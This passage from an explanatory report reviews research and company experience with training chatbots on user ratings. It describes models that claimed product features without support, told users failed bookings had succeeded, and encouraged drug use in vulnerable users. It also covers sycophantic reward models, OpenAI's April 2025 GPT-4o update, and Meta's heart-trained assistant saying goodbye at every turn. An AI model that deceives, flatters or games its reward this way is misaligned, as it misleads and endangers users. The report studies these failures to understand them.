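| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. Before training, the assistant's information supported about 73 per cent of its claims that the product had the feature. Afterwards it supported only 39 per cent. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, these beliefs were much less closely related to what it told customers but not clearly less accurate, so the unsupported claims don't seem to have come from mistaken beliefs.

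*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained directly to persuade. Rewarding models only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on the methods used could prevent some of this misbehaviour while making the models more persuasive.

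### Training on simulated thumbs

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped run an experiment on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the conversations rated most positively and most negatively. They then used the new version in the next round.

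In the conversations, users discussed personal problems with a chatbot therapist, tried to book a trip, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political topics. In the booking conversations, the tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted it to. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family changed in the same way.

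At first all the simulated users rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they reduced the share who did so to as little as 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and still gave everyone else sound advice.

A simplified case shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2 per cent of users give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement, and the other 98 per cent give one only to sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100 per cent. The formula for optimisation pressure applies to each prompt separately, so the majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority if the prompts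 reveal which group a user belongs to. The company would see approval rise by only two points, and would probably take that as an improvement.

Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also didn't detect the problem. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model, because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful answers. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

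Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, it led the chatbot to stop lying about successful bookings and instead try to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filtering model had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what works on annotators in general, but it can't pick out the gullible ones. When users do the rating, however, their own messages can reveal a great deal about them.

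### What simulated users cannot show

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them. The researchers chose the situations and told the simulated users how to react. In the conversations about trying something harmful, they arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. They acknowledge that this was unrealistic.

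The simulated vulnerable users were also easy to spot, since a note in the prompt described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist. The chatbot could still target them when the notes left out gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them from the other users. A real chatbot would have to find such differences in people's messages or in stored information about them.

Real ratings would also be much scarcer. If users rated 0.6 per cent of answers, as the developers at Google did, a million answers would yield 6,000 ratings. A vulnerable group of 2 per cent would supply about 120 if its members rated as often as everyone else. That might be too few to teach a chatbot anything about the group, or enough for a company that retrains repeatedly on a very large volume of conversations. A simulation that supplies as many ratings as the researchers want can't show which is true.

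Simulated users also don't quarrel with their families over the advice, regret it a week later or switch to another chatbot. An experiment on real people could capture these reactions, but Williams and colleagues point out that it would be expensive and could be unethical, since it might involve encouraging someone's drug habit to see how they rate the answer.

### Reward models that abandon the right answer

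Researchers can test part of the process without users by examining the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They kept only the questions where the model scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model now scored that answer highest.

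| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0 per cent in the first column and 100 per cent in the second. The second column helps to separate agreement with the user from general confusion. Every model had chosen the right answer without a suggestion, so a user suggesting that same answer shouldn't change the result. But DeBERTa chose it only 60 per cent of the time when the user suggested it, so almost any suggestion seems to have disrupted its choices. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy. It almost never changed from the right answer when the user also favoured it, but switched to the user's wrong answer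 more than half the time.

A reward model's size and training both seem to affect how often it follows wrong suggestions. The two Skywork-Qwen models were trained the same way, and the smaller one followed wrong suggestions nearly twice as often. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are the same size and belong to the same family of language models, but the first followed wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the second. A company's choice of reward model could therefore greatly affect how much its training rewards sycophancy.

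Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from reward models without retraining them. Before it computes a score, a reward model represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that reflects hedging, for example, they averaged h over answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", subtracted the average for the same answers without those words, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from every answer:

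new h = h − α · (p · h) · p

Here p · h measures how strongly the answer points in that direction, and α, usually 1, sets how much of it to remove.

The correction worked fairly well for simple features. Before it was applied, hedging a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent, so training on their scores would teach a chatbot to sound sure of itself. The correction reduced this penalty in all five models, and they still tended to score direct answers higher when they could identify the correct one. It also reduced length bias. DeBERTa had favoured long answers, whereas some newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

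However, removing a bias makes the reward fairer without teaching the reward model any mathematics, and the gains in correctness were small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, correcting for length raised accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. On a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

The same method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This makes sense if users are often right, because agreement with them is a clue to correctness as well as a source of bias. The experiment tested only questions with checkable answers and didn't train a chatbot on the rewards, so it can't show how much of the bias would reach users.

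### From preference data to user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the preferences used for training, the instructions given to AI judges, and the personal information a chatbot has when it answers.

The researchers began with three public datasets of human preferences. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer validated the user's claims, then checked whether people had preferred the more validating answer.

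| Collection | Preferred answer more validating | About the same | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (site visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more validating answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. This is evidence against the simple account that people generally reward flattery and models learn it from them.

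When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters chose the more validating answer 23.4 points more often than the less validating one. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture that bias is strongest when the same person asks and judges. But the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show that this caused the difference.

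Next the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge's approval in place of a human's. They chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had another model write grading instructions for each, some emphasising the value and others favouring its opposite. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

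After 1,000 training steps, models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases if they had been trained to emphasise a value, and in 36.9 per cent if they had been trained on its opposite. The gap of 2.95 percentage points was modest, but it was up from 0.34 points after ten steps and still growing. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this problem. For 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Training with an AI judge instead of users can therefore still reward agreement, but doesn't always do so.

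The largest of the three effects required no training. The researchers gave 14 finished models a paragraph describing the user, followed by a message containing a claim. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Describing somebody else made little difference. Describing the user also made little difference in some models, which suggests that developers can limit the effect.

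The three effects aren't directly comparable. The first is a pattern in people's choices, and the researchers didn't train a model on those choices. The other two were measured in different models, and the users in the last test were fictional. But the targeting that Williams and colleagues found is more plausible when a chatbot has user profiles, because they give it the kind of information it would need to recognise which users want agreement.

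### Anthropic's best-of-N test

In Anthropic's thumbs data, users gave more approval than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of the company's reward models, which it calls preference models, would favour such answers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision. They told a smaller model to give such answers and kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and Opus judged whether each was disempowering. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to see how often the preference model picked a disempowering answer as the number of answers it chose from grew.

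For comparison, the researchers added two artificial selectors. The first always chose a disempowering answer if there was one, and the second always avoided them. These show how far selection could have moved the results. For example, if a fifth of a model's answers were disempowering, the first selector would find one among 32 answers more than 99 per cent of the time.

When Anthropic's standard preference model was used to select from more answers, the share of disempowering ones changed little. This partly counters the concern raised by the thumbs data. If the model had scored such answers much higher than others, selecting its top-scoring answers should have made them much more common.

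Differences in how generously people rate can affect the thumbs data but not this test, because best-of-N sampling compares several answers to the same message.

This is only partly reassuring. The preference model didn't reliably steer Claude away from disempowering answers, and a flat average could hide prompts on which it favoured them. Opus also sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference, and random grading errors would make a real trend look flatter. Most importantly, Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone might have favoured different answers, but the researchers didn't test one.

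## What OpenAI and Meta found when they trained on user reactions

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on real users' reactions and published their findings. The companies could measure things that real users do and simulated ones don't, such as getting bored, complaining in public or coming back the next day. They published much less about whether the answers were correct.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

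On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. After monitoring it over the weekend, the company decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, staff limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

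OpenAI's updates combine many small training changes that engineers first test separately. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a reasonable case for it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally does. The company called all of this an early assessment.

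Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of an agreeable one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points towards the agreeable answer. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the agreeable answer 0.2 points ahead, and training starts pushing the model towards agreeable answers. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time and checked only which answer scored higher would have passed all three.

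OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from it. Thumbs ratings also weren't entirely new to OpenAI's training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, describes them as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach models its principles. The statement attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and doesn't mention the other changes.

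Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a blunter account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, because giving more weight to users' approval reduces the main reward's influence. But only OpenAI's account includes other changes that may have mattered.

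Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version to which OpenAI had just returned. If the extra thumbs reward arrived only in April, it can't have made the March version sycophantic.

According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o was trained on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. People liked the model, but early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. We would expect this if users' choices mostly rewarded something other than correctness, though the report gives no figures and doesn't identify the versions.

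### Why the tests didn't stop it

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B test. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI says some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, and the company relied on users' reactions when it decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

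The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because the test counted thumbs-up, which training had rewarded the model for earning. The model could have passed by learning either to help people or to flatter them. The daily return rate was a more independent check, since OpenAI doesn't list it among the training rewards, but it agreed with the thumbs-up result.

Serious harm to a few users would also barely change an average over all users. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be about 70. If all 70 switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. But a user whose delusion the chatbot had just confirmed would be unlikely to switch.

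ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the launch. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. These complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B test, because a small, loud group can hate a model that the average user likes. People who ask a deliberately bad question also know what the answer should be, whereas someone with a sincere business plan may be pleased to hear that it is brilliant. Still, OpenAI was monitoring user feedback that weekend, so users helped expose the problem they had helped cause.

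### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, hallucination (made-up information) or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it reported that it had changed how it uses feedback, but did not explain how. It also said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

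Long-term measures could reveal some problems that a thumbs-up misses, such as advice that backfires a week later. But OpenAI says one measure it watches is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and HH had raised daily returns. People return to a chatbot both because it is useful and because it agrees with them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people kept finding the agreeable chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, so measuring over a longer period doesn't by itself show which reason brought them back.

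### Meta trains on hearts

Meta's account is much more useful for judging user reactions, because its researchers changed only the weight on one reward and published the numbers. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on the heart predictor, the reward model that estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

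Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold on a message to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Hearts are most common in conversations involving companionship, recommendations or personal writing.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, meaning whether a new user is still active 8 to 14 days after starting. After adjusting for first-day use of the assistant, they found that an increase of 10 percentage points in hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

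These differences are small. If 30 per cent of users normally stay, 8 per cent higher odds would raise that to just under 32 per cent. The differences also don't show that more hearts would make anyone stay, because someone who likes the assistant on the first day will probably both leave hearts and come back. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the training would have had a tiny effect. At best, it raised the heart rate from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent, which would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent if the retention figures use the share of messages that got a heart.

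Each version then answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Heart predictor's average score | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

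The training achieved its aim, with the three versions receiving roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The larger gain is well beyond chance, but the smaller one is less certain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

Han and colleagues put the fall in helpfulness at 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only the gaps between helpfulness scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that the baseline's answer would win about 52 per cent of comparisons, and a gap of 0.25 about 56 per cent. Annotators would therefore hardly notice the first loss, but they would notice the second over many answers.

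The paper's introduction overstates the results for the version with the higher weight when it describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. Safety got slightly worse in both versions. One likely reason is that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one, so the heart predictor gives some proper refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

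They also read the answers and found that the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks. Length barely changed, so users weren't simply rewarding longer answers. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A warmer tone may be a real improvement there, because warmth is part of what people want from those conversations. The same gain in hearts would be much weaker evidence of better answers to questions about drug doses.

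### What a 0.95 correlation does and doesn't show

The heart predictor worked very well. Before the main experiment, Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each model had changed the heart rate in its live A/B test. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is strong.

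The predictor's scores remained mostly reliable after the researchers trained on it at these weights, although heavy optimisation often makes a reward model's predictions unreliable. Its average score rose by 18 and 33 per cent for the two heart-trained versions, and live hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent.

But this correlation compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it would be high whether users were rewarding good advice or bad. For example, if users who ask how much leftover amoxicillin to take for flu tend to give hearts to replies that recommend five days of it, a good predictor will score those replies highly, even though antibiotics don't treat flu. A model that gives those replies will then get more hearts, as predicted. A better predictor measures perceived quality more precisely, but that doesn't show how closely perceived quality matches answer quality.

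Han and colleagues found that although people leave hearts on factual answers they believe to be correct, the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. They judged it likely to be useful only for tone and style. They recommend using it in model release decisions only alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety.

Another of their accuracy figures, an AUC of 0.85, needs more caution. It means that, given one answer that got a heart and one that didn't, the predictor gave the first a higher score 85 per cent of the time. But the two answers usually came from different conversations, so the predictor could do well by recognising the kind of conversation. Suppose a tenth of all answers occur in affectionate chats, and these get 80 per cent of the hearts. A predictor that recognised affectionate chats and ignored the answers would also have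 an AUC of 0.85. The AUC therefore doesn't show that the real predictor learned more than that, although it must have, since it could rank ten models that all answered the same prompts.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to rank two answers to the same message from reactions to separate answers. Accuracy was only 3 per cent lower than with direct comparisons. However, they made the test data by splitting up pairs that annotators had already compared. Unlike real hearts, this data included a careful judge's rating of every answer and about equal numbers of good and bad ratings in every kind of conversation.

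### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people who have enjoyed a chat leave a heart when it ends. Training the model to get hearts therefore taught it to say goodbye. With the higher weight, it sometimes did so at every turn, even to a user typing gibberish and to another who had only said "ok".

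The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, but they account for little of the rise in hearts. The share of answers with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those answers was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2 per cent, but the total rose by 28 per cent. Most of the remaining increase probably came from the cheerful tone. A company could therefore remove every unnecessary "bye" and keep nearly all of the extra hearts, but it would know no more about whether the answers had improved.

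Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of the missing questions were no loss, since "How can I help you further?" is often filler, but others mattered more. In one example, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline model offers to listen and ends by asking what is on their mind. The answer predicted to be more likely to get a heart says that tough times are temporary and lists sources of support, but leaves out that question. Although this answer is a better place to end a conversation, it is less useful for finding out what is wrong.

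Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. This should allow the chatbot to say goodbye when the user expects it and discourage goodbyes elsewhere. They hadn't tested the idea, and it would depend on the helpfulness model giving low scores to any other unhelpful way the chatbot learned to earn hearts.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

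Meta's second report covers a different product, the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Meta A/B tested eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024.

The tests mainly measured engagement and did not try to measure whether answers were correct. Engagement breadth is how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and engagement depth is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at least once. Measuring both is useful because if casual users give up, depth can rise without anyone chatting more, but breadth will fall.

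The best versions raised engagement breadth by 8.8 per cent and engagement depth by 19.4 per cent. According to an AI judge, the characters also broke their creators' instructions less often, in 5.8 per cent of cases in version 8 compared with 26.6 per cent in version 2. But the score on a basic programming test fell from 70 per cent in version 8 to 56 per cent in version 14, while engagement mostly rose. The drop hardly matters for a chatbot that plays characters, but it shows that people's enthusiasm for a model doesn't always follow its correctness.

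Nie and colleagues paid trained annotators to rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were, then fitted a preference model to the rankings. The main reward came from this model rather than from users' reactions. They preferred this approach because they could control the quality of the annotators' comparisons, whereas the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

They also trained models to predict users' reactions. The models that predicted whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up were consistent enough to be useful. In a small study, both ranked successive versions of the chatbot in much the same order as the annotators' preference model did.

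### Four biases in predicting reactions

Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

People skip the rating button when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then rate the concrete answer that follows. The question may have made that answer possible, but the predictor learns only that questions get few ratings, so it scores a long, immediate answer higher.

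Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night". This pattern resembles Meta's problem with goodbyes more closely than the sycophancy in ChatGPT, to which Nie and colleagues compare it, because a polite farewell doesn't express agreement with the user's beliefs.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model that predicts ratings can score well by recognising the use while learning little about the reply.

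A user who was already happy three messages ago is more likely to rate the latest reply well. The predictors gave too much weight to signs of earlier satisfaction and too little to the reply itself.

When a system compares several replies to one message, the use and the earlier conversation are the same for each reply, so much of the error from uneven ratios and earlier context cancels out. The predictor has still learned less than its accuracy suggests. The biases from delayed feedback and endings don't cancel, because they depend on what the reply says. A reply that asks a question scores lower than one that doesn't, and a reply that says good night scores higher, so training can push the model to ask fewer questions and say good night more often.

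Meta therefore used the predictors only as extra scores in best-of-N sampling. The best-scoring reply to each message went into the training data if its score was high enough, and the next version of the chatbot was trained to imitate these examples.

Meta's method can only select from replies that existing models already write, which limits how far it can push the predicted score. Reinforcement learning can keep raising a score for thousands of steps and end up with replies that no earlier model would have produced, like the assistant that said goodbye at every turn. But Meta still selects replies that the predictor scores highly, and it repeats the selection with each new version. If users give more thumbs-up to long answers than to replies that ask a question, a small preference could build up over many rounds. To catch some changes of this kind, Nie and colleagues track features such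 as length, formatting and emojis in both the training data and the model's replies.

Controlling the reward may not be enough. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the chatbot couldn't earn reward directly by using them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. Another possibility is that the reward favoured cheerful wording, and the model used more emojis as its wording became more cheerful.

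### What went wrong with version 12

Nie and colleagues cite the failure of version 12 as a second reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning. Before launch, the reward model scored version 12's reply higher than the previous version's for 70.7 per cent of real users' messages, the highest figure for any version. But in the A/B test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

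The 70.7 per cent came from the preference model, which Meta had trained on annotators' rankings, so it doesn't show that the chatbot learned to seek thumbs-up ratings. The measure has "user" in its name because the messages came from the public product rather than Meta's internal testing. The report elsewhere describes user signals as auxiliary rewards, so they may have played some part in training version 12, but it doesn't say that they did.

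Version 12 is mainly evidence that a company can over-optimise annotators' approval too. That supports caution about learned rewards in general, including predictors of thumbs, but it doesn't show that thumbs are worse than annotators' approval. Version 12 does bear on thumbs indirectly, because the predicted scores for thumbs-up and continuing the chat also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. A developer who used those scores as a second check would probably have had no warning.

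The last five versions also suggest which warning signs are worth watching.

| Version | Win rate on users' messages | Win rate on internal messages | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

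Nie and colleagues concluded that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, and they write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit. But their appendix shows that version 14 exceeded it, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did very well. Their other warning sign, a high win rate on users' messages combined with one well below 50 per cent on internal messages, seems more reliable. Only version 12 showed this pattern, which suggests that its replies had improved only where the reward model had been trained to judge them. However, this is a single case, and version 12's fall in depth was small, with a margin of error from about −5.6 to −0.2 per cent.

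### Company practice since then

Despite these findings, the companies have not given up on user reactions, though they have changed what they use alongside them. Meta's March 2026 report on its characters still recommends using user reactions to select examples. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that they may train on rated conversations.

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents show the contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Contractors have no stake in the user's ideas, so using them should reduce the bias that arises when people judge answers to their own questions. The practice also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove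 personal details, but it acknowledges that some still get through.

Written rules can also counteract the influence of user ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", as in questions about how long a child's sugar high lasts, where users may give a thumbs-up to the wrong reply. A rule alone isn't enough, though. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI released the GPT-4o update anyway because no launch test checked for it.

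Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now choose a style such as "friendly" and set how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. This is a sensible use of feedback, because users are the best judges of which tone they like. If the setting changes only the tone, a friendly chatbot can still tell users when they are wrong.

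Commercial pressure to please users remains. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

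## Studies of what user feedback is good for

A paid annotator judging a chatbot's cover letter sees only the request and the text. The person who asked for the letter also knows which job they want, which parts of their career they would rather not mention and, a few weeks later, whether they got an interview.

### What outsiders miss

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts with the emotions readers saw in them. Agreement between writers and readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators have to make a similar guess about what the person who wrote a prompt wanted.

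Outsiders also have trouble telling whether an answer worked. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers read 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and judged whether the chatbot had completed each user's task. They agreed on 62 per cent of labels, compared with about 49 per cent expected by chance (a kappa of 0.25). Much of the disagreement came from conversations without a real task, such as one where the user only said "Hi", so they would probably have agreed more often on ordinary requests.

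In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of paid annotators guessed which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more, or whether the two were about the same. They gave the same answer 47.4 per cent of the time. When two annotators disagree, at most one can be right, so their average accuracy was at most about 74 per cent. The users seem to have been simulated, so this is only a rough guide to how well annotators judge real users' satisfaction.

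Annotators may not hold a firm view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, which reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Users who choose to rate an answer to their own question have more reason to hold an opinion, though it may still be mistaken.

### Are engaged users better judges?

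Users' knowledge of what they needed helps them notice some bad answers but not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users notice 90 per cent of answers that miss their need and 20 per cent of answers with factual errors. Annotators with time to look things up notice 40 and 60 per cent. If a share m of bad answers miss the need and the rest contain factual errors, then

share noticed by users = 0.9m + 0.2(1 − m)

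share noticed by annotators = 0.4m + 0.6(1 − m)

and users do better once m passes 4/9, or about 44 per cent. As chatbots make fewer factual errors, m should rise and the case for asking users should get stronger. The calculation leaves out users' preference for agreement, which counts against them whatever m is.

Using chatbots often doesn't teach people medicine or law, and in the experiments with known answers, people who felt familiar with a topic were no better at spotting errors. This weakens the case for favoring feedback from engaged users, which is that they have seen many answers, know what a chatbot can do and care enough to respond.

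In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on users' follow-up messages, taken either from 1,268 people who had contributed a few each or from ten people with many conversations each. The amount of data was about the same, but the larger group's messages produced the better model. A company may therefore learn more from occasional remarks by many users than from frequent remarks by a few, even if those few are good judges.

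Nobody seems to have published a direct test in which engaged users, occasional users and annotators judge the same answers and experts check the facts. Without one, the evidence that engaged users can tell whether an answer met their need is much stronger than the evidence that they can tell whether it is factually correct, except when they can try the answer out.

### Programmers who keep or delete the code

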